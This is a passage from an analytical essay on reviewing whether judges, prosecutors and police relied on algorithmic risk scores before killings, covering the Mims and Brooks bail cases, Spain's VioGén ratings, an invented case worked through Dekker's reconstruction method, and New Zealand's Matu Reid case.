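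San Francisco's figures count against Siddall's generalisation. Skog and Lacoe found that between May 2016 and December 2019, judges there released the person by the first hearing on the charges in 27% of the cases marked "Release Not Recommended". Of those released, 60% went to assertive case management. So about one in six people with the recommendation Mims should have had were released to assertive case management, as he was. That figure averages over many judges and includes people who got the recommendation because of their charges, not their scores, so it isn't the probability that Reardon would have released Mims anyway. But it does mean we can't assume that a correct score would have kept him in jail.

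The score may also have affected the decision through the prosecutor. If the form had recommended against release, King might have asked for detention, and Reardon might have agreed without studying the form herself. A replay of the case that changed only the judge's copy of the score and kept King's statement the same would not show this indirect effect.

The accuracy of San Francisco's assessments is still in dispute. Sheriff's staff checked 22 of them and judged them 98% accurate. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) objected that the sample was too small, since the agency had completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, and put the margin of error at 20 to 21%. The court has announced that the county's probation department will take over pretrial services.

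### Milwaukee: a high score and a low bail

The Milwaukee case began with an earlier prosecution. The dates below come mainly from FOX6 News' *Darrell Brooks trial* and Clare Amari's reporting for Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom.

- **July 2020:** Prosecutors charge Darrell Brooks with three felonies, alleging that he shot at his nephew. The court sets bail at $10,000 and lowers it to $7,500 in August.
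- **February 2021:** The court lowers the bail to $500. Brooks posts it in May.
- **2 November 2021:** Police arrest Brooks, who has allegedly run over the mother of his child with his car.
- **5 November:** Prosecutors charge him and request bail of $1,000. Court Commissioner Cedric Cornwall sets that amount.
- **11 November:** Brooks's mother posts the bail.
- **16 November:** Milwaukee's jail hands Brooks over to the Waukesha County sheriff. A Waukesha court releases him the same day in a child-support case.
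- **21 November:** Brooks drives through the Waukesha Christmas parade, killing six people and injuring more than 60.

Some early reports, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Christmas parade hit-and-run renews questions around bail*, dated the payment to two days before the attack. That can't be right if Brooks left Milwaukee's jail on 16 November.

FOX6 News reported that an investigator from JusticePoint, an organisation that prepares assessments for the court, filed Brooks's PSA on 5 November, the day of the bail hearing. Brooks scored 4 for the risk of missing a hearing and 6, the maximum, for the risk of a new arrest. The report also mentioned an untreated serious illness. TMJ4's *Waukesha suspect's assessment peppered with red flags* lists the assessment's answers, including a pending charge and three or more earlier convictions for violence, so anyone can check the scores against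 the PSA's published weights. None of these news reports mentions an error in the scores.

Milwaukee's district attorney, John Chisholm, explained the prosecutor's part to a county committee on 2 December. WUWM's *Milwaukee DA blames human error for low bail in previous case* gives the fullest account. The assistant prosecutor was in the middle of a jury trial and also reviewing nearly two dozen felony cases, including Brooks's. She told Chisholm she could not see the assessment because nobody had uploaded it to the case management system. She saw that the previous bail was $500 and doubled it. Chisholm called this human error, but he also described her working conditions. His office had lost six prosecutor positions since 2018, and the county's chief judge told the same committee that 1,600 felony cases were waiting, according to WPR's *'There are no excuses'*.

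The $500 was a poor guide to risk. Chisholm explained that Brooks had demanded a speedy trial, that the court could not provide one because it was busy with another trial, and that the law then required a review of whether to keep him in custody. The court reduced the bail because of its own delay, not because Brooks had become less dangerous. Someone who saw only the amount could not have known that. If Chisholm's account is right, the prosecutor relied heavily on the $500 figure rather than on the risk score.

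News organisations differ on whether the prosecutor could have seen the score. FOX6 News reported that she "failed to even look" at it because she was overloaded, which suggests it was available. WUWM and WPR both reported Chisholm's testimony that it wasn't in the system. Their version is closer to the source, though Chisholm was passing on what his employee had told him. A log of when someone uploaded the assessment, and who opened it, could settle this. A no-fault review would recommend that the county fix the upload if the file was missing, or give prosecutors fewer cases or an alert if she had the file but no time to open it.

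The reports don't establish whether the assessment reached Cornwall before the hearing, or whether he opened it. The form was meant to help the court set bail, so he may have had it even if the prosecutor did not. TMJ4 reported that the court had overlooked the red flags, but it appears to have inferred this from the low bail. Cornwall may simply have accepted the prosecutor's figure. A defence lawyer told TMJ4 that some bails in Milwaukee's intake court are "set routinely" because of the volume of cases.

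According to TMJ4, the assessment shows that Brooks was "assigned a GPS monitoring device". This might show that Cornwall used the assessment, but it is unclear whether the device was a recommendation or a condition that somebody had ordered. If Cornwall ordered the device because of the assessment, he relied on the assessment for that condition, however low the cash amount was.

Under the Wisconsin constitution at the time, judges could use cash bail only to make sure that the accused returned to court, as Amari explains. They could consider public safety only when setting other conditions, such as an ankle monitor. The score of 4 for a missed hearing could therefore have been a lawful reason to raise the cash amount, but the score of 6 for a new arrest could not. In practice, judges often set high bail for serious charges, reasoning that a person facing a long sentence might flee, and Amari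 calls $1,000 unusually low. Still, an official could have read and believed the assessment but kept bail modest because of the law.

### The missing recording

No recording of Cornwall's hearing survives. An official told Fox News that the digital recording was "damaged", but the Associated Press (2021) reported a different explanation from the court administrator, Holly Szablewski. She said the court had been streaming its hearings during the pandemic, and the streaming system did not work properly with the older audio system, so nothing was recorded for four days. Her explanation fits better with FOX6 News' *Darrell Brooks' lost bail hearing record among dozens over 3 days*, which found that the audio of dozens of other hearings was also missing. Officials noticed the problem only when reporters asked for a copy.

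The only remaining record of Darrell Brooks's bail hearing before a Milwaukee commissioner is a short paragraph on the state courts' website, according to Wisconsin Right Now's *Darrell Brooks Bail Hearing Recording Does Not Exist Due to 'Technical Issues'* (2021). FOX6 News first reported that court rules require a word-for-word record of every hearing, but a spokesman for the Wisconsin Supreme Court then said that recording is optional for bail hearings before commissioners, although Milwaukee normally does it. Wisconsin Right Now's *Darrell Brooks* (2021) reported that a transcript exists of an earlier hearing at which a judge reduced Brooks's bail. The site is partisan, but anyone can check its claims about court records with the courts.

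A recording would have shown whether anyone mentioned the assessment and whether Cornwall gave a reason for the amount, but it might not have shown whether the score affected him. The San Francisco transcript survives, but the part KTVU published doesn't settle whether the score affected Reardon.

### What the public accounts leave open

We don't know what Reardon would have ordered if the form had recommended against release. Nobody has established whether Cornwall even saw the score. If he didn't, he can't have relied on it directly, though an assessment that reached the prosecutor might have changed the amount she requested and so the amount he set. If he did see it, the low bail doesn't prove that he ignored it, because without the score he might have set bail even lower or not ordered monitoring.

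A reviewer could ask both officials about their decisions, but neither would find it easy to answer freely. French's family publicly blamed Reardon for his death, and Wisconsin Right Now reported that the court had moved Cornwall out of criminal cases.

| | Mims, San Francisco, 11 July 2017 | Brooks, Milwaukee, 5 November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Six points, in the zone for conditional release. Two points were missing, and the correct total would almost certainly have meant "Release Not Recommended" | 4 for a missed hearing and 6 for a new arrest, with no reported error |
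| Who had it | Judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer | Not the prosecutor, according to Chisholm. Unknown for the commissioner |
| Who opened it | The prosecutor said he had reviewed it. Staff reportedly showed it to the judge, but how closely she read it is unknown | Apparently not the prosecutor. Unknown for the commissioner |
| Decision | Release to assertive case management, as recommended | $1,000 bail, as the prosecutor requested |
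| Evidence for reliance | The order matched the recommendation, and the prosecutor vouched for the assessment in court | None for the cash amount. The GPS device might be evidence if the commissioner ordered it because of the assessment |
| What remains unknown | Whether the judge noticed the jail sentence in the criminal record, and what she and the prosecutor would have done with the correct score | Whether the assessment reached the commissioner in time, why he accepted $1,000, and whether the score would have changed the prosecutor's request |

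## Killings in Spain after a police algorithm's rating

Spain gives a reviewer many deaths and a single tool to study, whereas San Francisco and Milwaukee each give one death and one score. Since 2007, police everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country have used VioGén to rate women who report violence by a partner or former partner. By 2024, partners or former partners had killed 247 women after such a rating, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The newspaper found the ratings of 98 killed women, and 55 of those ratings were "negligible" or "low". Whether the score was bad and whether the police trusted it are separate questions, and answering either requires a comparison that the figure of 55 doesn't provide.

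### How a questionnaire becomes protection

When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her, checks other sources and fills in a form. The 2019 version has 35 questions about the violence, the man, the woman's circumstances and her view of the danger. The officer records, for example, whether the man has used a weapon or talked of suicide, and whether the woman has told him in the past six months that she wants to leave. The software weights the answers and adds them up.

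Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, an outside audit by a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the algorithm. A total of up to 9.353 meant negligible risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and anything higher extreme. The designers chose the cut-offs partly to fit the resources available for protection, so a low level reflects police capacity as well as danger.

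Each risk level requires the police to take certain measures. The table lists the main ones, as described in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the Interior Ministry. The deadlines are those reported by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers in Valencia, and they applied until the 2025 reform.

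| Level | Main police measures | Next rating due within |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | The same as for anyone who reports a crime, plus advice on self-protection | 90 days |
| Low | A 24-hour contact number, occasional calls, and a warning to the man that she has police protection | 60 days |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace, and an escort to court if needed | 30 days |
| High | Frequent patrols, pressure to move to a shelter or to relatives, and occasional checks on the man's movements | 7 days |
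| Extreme | Permanent protection and intensive checks on the man | 72 hours |

Before the level becomes final, the software summarises the answers and the officer indicates whether they agree with the result. An officer who disagrees can choose another level and give reasons. Under the 2019 rules, and still today, the officer may raise the level but not lower it.

This rule affects what a reviewer can infer from a file. If the final level is low, the software rated the case low or negligible and nobody raised it above low. A final level of medium may have come from the software, or an officer may have raised it from low. Officers who thought the level was too high had no way to lower it, so the file may well look as if they agreed with it.

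Officers also influence the score before they see it. The nine PSA factors come from criminal records, but officers filling in the VioGén form judge whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or whether he controls his partner. An officer who finds a woman's account alarming may answer yes more often and get a higher risk level. The risk level will then match the officer's own view partly because the officer's judgement went into the answers.

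In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation for the risk of very serious or lethal violence. It uses only some of the answers and can flag a case as being of "special relevance". The software then adds a notice to the police file recommending that the judge and prosecutor obtain a further expert assessment. Under the current rules, only cases rated medium or above can carry this flag.

From 30 June 2025, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) replaced the system with VioGén-2, which still uses no machine learning. The instruction abolished the negligible level, because serious assaults had sometimes followed a rating whose Spanish name, *no apreciado*, suggested that the police had found no risk. Officers can still raise a level, but must base this on signs that the form's questions don't capture. Cases at medium or above need a new rating within 15 days of the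 first one. Officers must also tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it.

The new rules let officers repeat the first form for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police file. A reviewer reading that file will not see whether an officer changed an answer after seeing the risk level, though system logs might record the change.

### What the 95% figure measured

Spanish officials told The New York Times that police accept the score about 95% of the time. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* attributes the figure to a 2014 study, and Eticas names its author, Jorge Zurita Bayona. The ministry's 2018 book, to which he contributed, explains that the software asks officers at the end of an assessment whether they agree with the automatic result, and about 95% of the answers are yes.

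The figure therefore measures only how often officers said they agreed with the level after seeing it. Officers who disagree must give reasons, which favours agreement. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told The New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. If VioGén worked that way, the ministry would have a record of how often the level changed an officer's mind.

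Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers are delegating their agency to the system, but a high rate of agreement can't establish such deference on its own. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of *officers* left the score unchanged. The original figure is a share of ratings, so a small number of sceptical officers could account for most of the changes.

It is also unclear how much the 95% figure reflects agreement on the first rating, which an officer makes soon after the assault. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women by January 2025. That is more than eight per woman, so most were repeats. If the 95% covers every kind of assessment, it mainly reflects routine follow-ups, in which there is often little to dispute. Agreement on the first rating could be higher or lower.

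The study is older than the 2019 form, the lethal-risk alert and VioGén-2. Nobody seems to have published a newer figure, and the BBC was still citing this one in 2025. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told BBC that there are no good answers on how police officers and others use the tool, because nobody has done the studies. (Researchers have measured override rates for other tools, but those rates can't fill this gap.)

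### Escarramán, Hemid and Lina

Stefany González Escarramán, 26, went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk negligible. The next day, with a swollen black eye, she asked a court for a restraining order. The New York Times reported that the judge refused, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death.

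This is better evidence of reliance than anything in the American cases, because the decision-maker named the score as a reason. It shows that the judge had the score and used it to justify the refusal, though the judge might still have refused the order without it because of the clean record. The judge may also have misread the level. "Negligible" meant the ordinary risk in the general population, without specific factors adding to it, but the Spanish term could easily suggest that the police had looked for danger and found none. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and to protect her.

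Lobna Hemid's case is more about the information that went into the form. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home near Madrid. An officer went through the 35 questions, the resulting risk rating was low, and the police did not raise it. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The police have not released the assessment, but The New York Times saw a separate police report, which recorded that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Her neighbours said the police had not questioned them, nor had the police questioned staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble.

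If that is right, the officer may have accepted a level that correctly reflected incomplete answers. A reviewer would want to know how many answers were "not known", and whether the officer had time to look further. A few days after the assault, a court granted Hemid a restraining order despite the low level. The level may have mattered more afterwards. Her brother-in-law said he asked her lawyer for help when the husband ignored the order, and heard that the police wouldn't act because the score was low. This is a grieving relative's second-hand account, but a reviewer could check it with the lawyer and the police unit. Police normally rated a case again after the protection hearing, so there may have been a second rating that the newspaper doesn't mention.

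In January 2025, Lina, whose surname the BBC did not give, reported her former partner in Benalmádena. VioGén rated her risk as medium. A court in Málaga refused her a restraining order, and three weeks later she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested the former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his key.

This refusal is hard to attribute to deference to a reassuring score, because most women received a lower rating than medium. The court authorities did not let the BBC speak to the judge. Another judge in Málaga, Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, said that VioGén is one of several things she considers. She sometimes grants orders to women rated at negligible or low risk and refuses them to women rated at medium or high risk. The judge in this case may work differently.

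The risk level affected how soon the police had to reassess the case. At medium risk they had 30 days, and Lina died before the deadline. Under the 15-day limit in the 2025 protocol, a new rating would have been due before her death, but it is not known whether it would have raised her level.

### Comparing killed women with all women

The New York Times counted the 98 cases itself by collecting the ratings in reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. People often describe the count as a judicial review. The Interior Ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247 women.

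Martínez Garay and colleagues give different numbers. Their figures for 2007 to 2016, 2019 and 2020 add up to 97 killed women with a known risk level, 73 of them rated negligible or low. The two counts cover different years and may also use different ratings. For example, one may use each woman's first rating and the other her last rating before she was killed.

Either way, more than half of the women killed had a reassuring risk level. Judging the score from that figure requires knowing what share of all rated women had such a level.

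| Group | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|
| Killed women, New York Times count | 55 of 98 (56%) | 43 of 98 (44%) |
| Killed women, Martínez Garay and colleagues' figures | 73 of 97 (75%) | 24 of 97 (25%) |
| All active cases, yearly figures for 2015 to 2021 | 87% to 94% | 6% to 13% |
| All active cases, October 2025 | 85% | 15% |

Eticas compiled the yearly figures from official data. The 2025 figures come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), which lists 104,770 active cases, 89,006 of them low-risk.

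If the score carried no information, killed women would have the same mix of levels as everyone else, and around 90% of them would be at negligible or low. In fact fewer were. Let $p$ be the share of all women at the two lower levels and $q$ the share of killed women at those levels. The risk of being killed at medium or above, as a multiple of the risk at the lower levels, is then

$$\frac{(1-q)/(1-p)}{q/p}$$

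The result is about 7 with $p = 0.90$ and the newspaper's $q = 0.56$, and 3 with the Valencia researchers' $q = 0.75$. So women rated at the higher levels were several times more likely to be killed, as we would expect if the score worked.

A rougher calculation shows why most killings can still follow a low rating. Martínez Garay and colleagues report that between 2013 and 2015, killings followed in 0.01% of cases rated negligible risk, 0.02% of those rated low, 0.05% of those rated medium and 0.32% of those rated high. If the last three rates held for the cases active in October 2025, about 18 killings would be expected among low-risk cases, 7 among medium-risk cases and 3 among high-risk cases. In this example, a high-risk woman is 16 times as likely to be killed as a low-risk one, but nearly two thirds of the killings follow a low rating because most of the women are rated low.

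These comparisons are approximate. The table compares deaths over many years with snapshots of active cases, and a high level may last only a week before the next rating, so snapshots probably contain fewer high levels than first ratings do. If only 75% of first ratings were negligible or low, and the deaths were also counted by first rating, the multiple would fall to 2.4 on the newspaper's count and to 1, meaning no difference, on the other. But if patrols save some of the women at higher levels, the deaths understate how well the score identified them.

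The same caution applies to a complaint from the Madrid region. In March 2026 the regional government asked the central government to review VioGén-2's risk protocols, because three of the last four women killed in the region since October had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). It also asked for a dedicated study of the questionnaires. But 89% of the region's active cases were rated low in October 2025. Even if levels were assigned at random in those proportions, at least three of four victims would be rated low about 94% of the time. The questionnaires may deserve a review, but these four deaths are hardly any evidence that they are faulty.

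In 2024 the ministry told The New York Times that victims' scores give an inaccurate picture, because some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and others were committed by a different partner. It also said that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had helped to reduce violence against women. Its objections are reasonable, but its claim about reducing violence is less secure. That claim rests largely on a fall in repeat attacks, from 40% of cases to 15%, which other changes since 2007 could also have caused.

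Killings are so rare that even the lethal-risk alert flags far more cases than end in one. Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that about 16 women a year are killed after reporting their partner, and that the alert would flag about 13 of these cases at best. But it flagged around 11,000 cases in an average month of 2024. Jailing all those men would mean locking up about 846 for each killing prevented. The researchers therefore think the alert can justify more police protection, but not detention.

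These calculations don't measure how much officers relied on the score. Officers can accept an accurate score without thinking, or limit the harm from a poor one by using their own judgement. The acceptance rate in the fatal cases also needs to be compared with the rate in similar non-fatal cases. If officers accept 95% of all ratings, about 93 of 98 fatal cases would show acceptance even if it had not contributed to the deaths. Only a clearly higher rate in the fatal cases would suggest that accepting the score was part of the problem.

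### What a series of deaths can and can't show

Reviewing a series of cases can reveal a pattern that looks like bad luck in a single case. Hemid's tiredness during the interview might have been exceptional. But if reviewers found many "not known" answers in forty fatal files and far fewer in comparable files, they would have good reason to change how officers conduct interviews.

Hemid was born in Morocco. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2021, relative to population, about five times as many foreign-born as Spanish-born women were killed after reporting their partner. Yet foreign-born women were overrepresented at the lower risk levels. The ministry attributes this to their reporting fewer new attacks after the first complaint. The researchers suspect that these women suffer as many new attacks or more but go back to the police less often, in which case the score would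 underestimate their risk. The higher rate of killings makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Foreign-born women also report partner violence more often, so killings per complaint would be a fairer comparison than killings per resident.

The published series contains little about how officers relied on the score. The judicial reports gave the newspaper victims' risk levels, but not officers' reasons for leaving them unchanged. If officers were asked how they had used the score, either for those reports or by the national team that examines such homicides, their answers had not reached Medina by 2025. VioGén-2 creates a new opportunity to collect such accounts, because a specialist police unit must now add a report to the system after every killing or attempted killing. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad requires that report to contain all the information gathered and analysed, but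 the clause doesn't mention asking the officer who confirmed the level why they did so.

A larger problem is that a review of deaths leaves out every case in which somebody's judgement prevented one. Suppose the software rates 10,000 women low and officers raise 500 of them to medium. Ten of the 500 would have been killed, but patrols save them all. Another ten women die among the 9,500 whose level stayed low. Reviewers will find ten deaths, all after an officer accepted the score. They would find the same ten deaths if none of the 500 had been in danger. Reviewers therefore can't judge from the deaths alone whether officers are good at spotting the software's mistakes.

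Such a review would miss people like Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain. She told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her risk as low because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Her attacker went to prison. A reviewer could learn from her case how a wrong risk level gets corrected.

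To learn how officers relied on the scores, reviewers would have to compare each fatal case with cases that had similar answers but no death, including some in which an officer raised the risk level. Attempted killings would also help, because the woman can describe what she told the police. Records for this comparison probably exist. The software prompts officers for reasons each time they disagree with an assessment, and if they had disagreed with 5% of the 7.1 million assessments, there would be more than 350,000 disagreements. But the ministry has rarely let academics use VioGén's data, the BBC reported, and the ministry's head of gender violence research is wary of an external audit because he fears it could compromise the women's security.

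## What records and system logs can show

A reviewer investigating a single death starts with one file, whose records can usually establish what the software calculated, when someone received the result and what that person did next. The records are much weaker evidence of how that person interpreted the result.

An invented police case illustrates what records and system logs can and cannot show. One Friday night, police arrest a man for hitting his partner. An officer fills in a ten-question risk form, the software rates him low risk, and she releases him with an order to stay away from the woman. Two days later, he kills his partner. Under local rules, an officer may release a low-risk suspect on her own authority, needs a sergeant's approval to release a medium-risk suspect, and must hold a high-risk suspect for court.

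### Building the timeline

On the first day, the reviewer should ask every agency and supplier involved to preserve what they hold, because logs and old software versions can disappear. The reviewer should then put every event into one list, with its source.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21:31–21:52 | The woman describes the assault. She mentions that he held a knife to her last winter | Body-worn camera |
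| 21:55 | The officer tells the custody desk to expect the man overnight | Radio recording |
| 22:05 | The dispatcher tells all units that four emergency calls are waiting | Radio recording |
| 22:14 | The officer opens the risk form | Software log |
| 22:19 | She submits it, and the software returns 7 points, "low" | Software log |
| 22:20 | She confirms the level after 40 seconds on the result page | Software log |
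| 22:24 | She phones the sergeant for 50 seconds | Phone record |
| 22:31 | She releases the man | Custody record |
| 23:40 | His nine-day-old conviction for assaulting a former partner reaches the police database | Database audit trail |

The order of log entries often matters more than their exact times, but each system keeps its own clock, so combined logs can show events in the wrong order. Suppose they show an officer calling her sergeant just after she received a risk score. If the phone company's clock ran six minutes ahead of the police server's, she called before she had the score, and they can't have discussed the result. To compare two clocks, the reviewer needs an event that both systems recorded, such as a phone call also heard on body-worn camera footage.

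Each kind of record proves something different.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which answers the software used | Whether they were true, and whether anyone asked the question |
| Tool version | Which weights and cut-offs applied that day | Whether users knew about a recent change |
| Score as displayed | The number, colour and wording on the screen | How the reader interpreted them |
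| Time opened | When someone using that account opened the page | Whether the account holder read or understood it |
| Override form and stated reason | That the person departed from the score, and the reason they were willing to write down | Whether that was the real reason |
| Messages to supervisors | What the sender chose to mention, and when | What people said by phone or in the corridor |
| Hearing recording | What people said aloud about the score | What the judge had read beforehand, or thought |
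| Written decision | The reasons the decision-maker gave | Whether those reasons produced the decision or came afterwards |

A reviewer who opens the case in today's software may see a new layout, so it's better to find a saved copy or screenshot from the time. Log entries can also mislead if colleagues share a login or the software loads the result page automatically. The officer's 40 seconds were enough to read the word "low", but they don't show that she read anything else.

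A missing log entry can be stronger evidence than a recorded one. If the log is complete and nobody opened the result before the release, the officer almost certainly didn't read it on screen. The reviewer would still have to rule out that she saw a printout or heard the risk level from a colleague. A missing recording is weaker evidence because it may only reflect a technical fault, as with the Milwaukee bail hearing.

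### Dekker's five steps

A timeline alone doesn't explain why people's actions made sense to them. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, sets out five steps for building that explanation from a list of events. His examples come mostly from aviation. He wants each step to leave a trail that others can check, and he treats the finished account as an approximation, open to revision.

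The first step is to list the events in the language of the work. The list should include "At 22:17 the officer answered 'no' to the weapon question" but not "the officer underestimated the danger". Dekker thinks even "decision making" is too large a term at this stage, because it covers so much behaviour. He also looks for points where people change course, since they may have come to see the situation differently. In this case, the officer expected at 21:55 to hold the man overnight, but she released him at 22:31.

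Next, the reviewer divides the events into episodes, in this case the interview, the form and the release. Accidents have no natural beginning, so the reviewer has to choose one and explain the choice. Dekker suggests starting with the first action, close to the incident, that set the rest in motion. A review that began with the form at 22:14 would leave out the knife and the officer's original plan, so the interview is a better place to start.

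The third thing to reconstruct is the conditions the officer was working in during each episode. When she finished the form, the screen showed a green banner with the word "low" and a large "confirm" button, and four calls were waiting. The conviction was not yet in the database. The camera had recorded the woman talking about the knife, but the officer couldn't play the footage at the custody desk.

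In the fourth step, the reviewer works out which of these things she probably noticed, given her goals and what she knew. Dekker distinguishes data that were available from data that people could observe while doing their work. After an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, Boeing listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left. As Dekker points out, such a list doesn't explain why the crew missed the turn.

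The officer answered "no" to the form's question "Has he used a weapon?" even though she had heard about the knife herself. The manual counts earlier incidents, but her training slides covered only the present one. Her answer was therefore wrong under the manual but reasonable given her training. She was also trying to protect the woman and get back to the waiting calls, and these goals conflicted.

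The reviewer uses concepts such as reliance only in the fifth step, and has to tie each one to entries in the list. The score arrived after the officer planned to hold the man and before his release, so it is plausible that she relied on it. But the dispatcher's message arrived in the same interval, and the sergeant may have told her to let him go. Deference has less support, because a quick click on "confirm" would look the same whether she had adopted the score without thought or already agreed with it.

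Dekker warns against explaining an accident by what people could have done to avoid it, such as "If she had held him, the woman would be alive." That statement doesn't explain why she released him. The question of reliance also concerns something that didn't happen, but it is about the reasons for her decision. "If the score had been medium, she would have held him" is a claim about why she released him, and it would be equally true or false if nobody had died.

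### Recalculating the score

The reviewer should first run the original answers through the version of the tool in use that night. If the result isn't 7, the software may have miscalculated, or somebody may have changed the answers since. The reviewer should then calculate the score twice more with corrected answers, first using only what the officer knew when she submitted the form, then adding what was already true but had not reached her.

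Suppose the invented tool treats 0 to 7 points as low, 8 to 13 as medium and 14 or more as high.

| Question (points for "yes") | As entered | As the officer knew it | As it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence tonight (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The woman is afraid of him (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recent separation (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Has used a weapon (3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Conviction for violence against a partner (4) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
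| The other five questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7, low | 10, medium | 14, high |

The difference between 7 and 10 comes from a gap between the manual and the training, which the police can correct. The difference between 10 and 14 comes from the slow database. Events after 22:19, such as the man buying a knife on Saturday, don't belong in any of the columns.

A percentage takes a little more work. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, explain that the OxRec's weights come from Cox regression, a statistical method designed to estimate patients' chances of survival. In the standard form of such a model, if correcting an answer changes the weighted sum by $\Delta$, the probability changes from $p$ to

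$$p' = 1-(1-p)^{e^{\Delta}}$$

Suppose a probation worker recorded that a man did not misuse drugs when he did, and the OxRec gave him an 8% risk of violence. The correct answer adds 0.4117 to the sum, so the corrected risk is $1 - 0.92^{1.51}$, or about 11.8%. Medium risk of violence starts at 10%, so one wrong answer moved him down a category. This assumes that the Dutch software applies the weights in the standard way and did the first calculation correctly. To correct a score that the faulty software produced, a reviewer would have to recalculate it from all thirteen answers.

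Some suppliers keep their formulas secret. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools*, note that experts may be able to examine such a tool only if a judge orders it, during a trial and under strict confidentiality. A no-fault review involves no trial, so reviewers could not get such an order. They could still ask the supplier to score both the original and corrected answers and return the results, but they would have to trust the supplier to use the right version of the tool.

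### Matu Reid and data that may have arrived late

On 20 July 2023, Matu Reid, 24, shot dead two workers at the Auckland construction site where he was employed. He also died there. He was serving five months of home detention for violence against a woman, including strangulation, and had permission to leave home for work. According to 1News' *Auckland shooter's troubled past included 'serious charges'* (2023), his probation officer had rated his risk of reoffending as low but his risk of harming others as high, and had recommended home detention.

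New Zealand's probation service uses an automated score called ROC*ROI, which estimates from criminal history the chance that someone will reoffend within five years. Officers also use the DRAOR, a more subjective tool that assigns 0, 1 or 2 to factors such as impulse control and employment. Ric Stevens, a reporter who had spent four years as a probation officer, suggested in the NZ Herald that Reid's rating may have been low because his strangulation conviction was not yet in the system when the officer assessed him.

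This is plausible because, according to the Department of Corrections' *Pre-sentence reports*, probation officers write these reports between conviction and sentence, so the latest conviction is always recent. To test the suggestion, a reviewer needs the date of the conviction, the time somebody entered it, and the time ROC*ROI ran. A database that keeps only current values isn't enough, because it will show the conviction without showing when it was entered, and the original score will look like a careless mistake. The reviewer also has to check whether the tool is supposed to count the offence the person is about to be sentenced for.

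Stevens didn't think the delay would have mattered much. Reid had only one other reported conviction, and Stevens estimated that even with the new conviction included, Reid's score would probably have been below 0.2999, which counts as "low". But Stevens had not seen the file, and was inferring from press reports and his own experience which tools the officer had used and what they had shown.

The official review had the power to check Stevens's suggestion. In *Terms of Reference for the Operational Review*, written the day after the shooting, Mason (2023) asked the chief probation officer to examine the assessments and professional decisions made before sentencing, with a draft due on 11 August. That would cover a late conviction, but the terms don't mention ROC*ROI, the DRAOR or the dates of data entry. The review was also to measure the work against the department's standards of practice,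 which an officer can meet with an out-of-date score. The terms only set questions for the review, so they aren't evidence for or against Stevens's suggestion.

In *A statement from Acting National Commissioner Sean Mason* (2023), Mason said on the day of the shooting that staff seemed to have managed Reid's risk appropriately. He drew on records showing that Reid had reported to his probation officer the day before, passed two drug tests and completed an alcohol and drug programme. These records show that Reid did what the sentence required, but not how anyone interpreted his combination of a low risk of reoffending and a high risk of harm.

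Other inquiries ran at the same time, including a police investigation and what Newshub's *Auckland CBD shooting* (2023) called a "coordinated learning review". The Independent Police Conduct Authority's *Police justified in shooting at armed offender at Auckland construction site* (2025) concerns the officers who confronted Reid. An incident can prompt several inquiries without any of them examining the risk score.

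### How many minutes people had

Timestamps give a rough upper limit on the time someone spent on a case. An officer might, for example, complete a ten-question form in five minutes. To interpret that time, the reviewer needs to compare it with her earlier forms. Five minutes may just be her usual pace, but if she normally takes twelve minutes on quiet nights and five when calls are waiting, she was probably under pressure.

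For a court, the reviewer can estimate the average time per case by dividing the sitting time, less breaks, by the number of cases. A judge who sits for 210 minutes, takes 30 minutes of breaks and hears 40 cases has an average of four and a half minutes for each. The judge may have even less time to read the reports. If all 40 pretrial reports arrived at 8:20 and the first hearing began at 9:00, the judge had at most an average of one minute to read each one beforehand. A contested case might take twenty minutes and a routine one two, so the recording of a hearing is better evidence of the time spent on that case than the average.

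The same arithmetic applies to the prosecutor in the Milwaukee case, who had nearly two dozen felony cases to review during a jury trial. Each hour outside the courtroom gave her about two and a half minutes per case. The trial transcript should show when the court adjourned, and the case management system may show when she opened each file. With both, a reviewer could estimate how much time she had for each case instead of just describing her as "overloaded".

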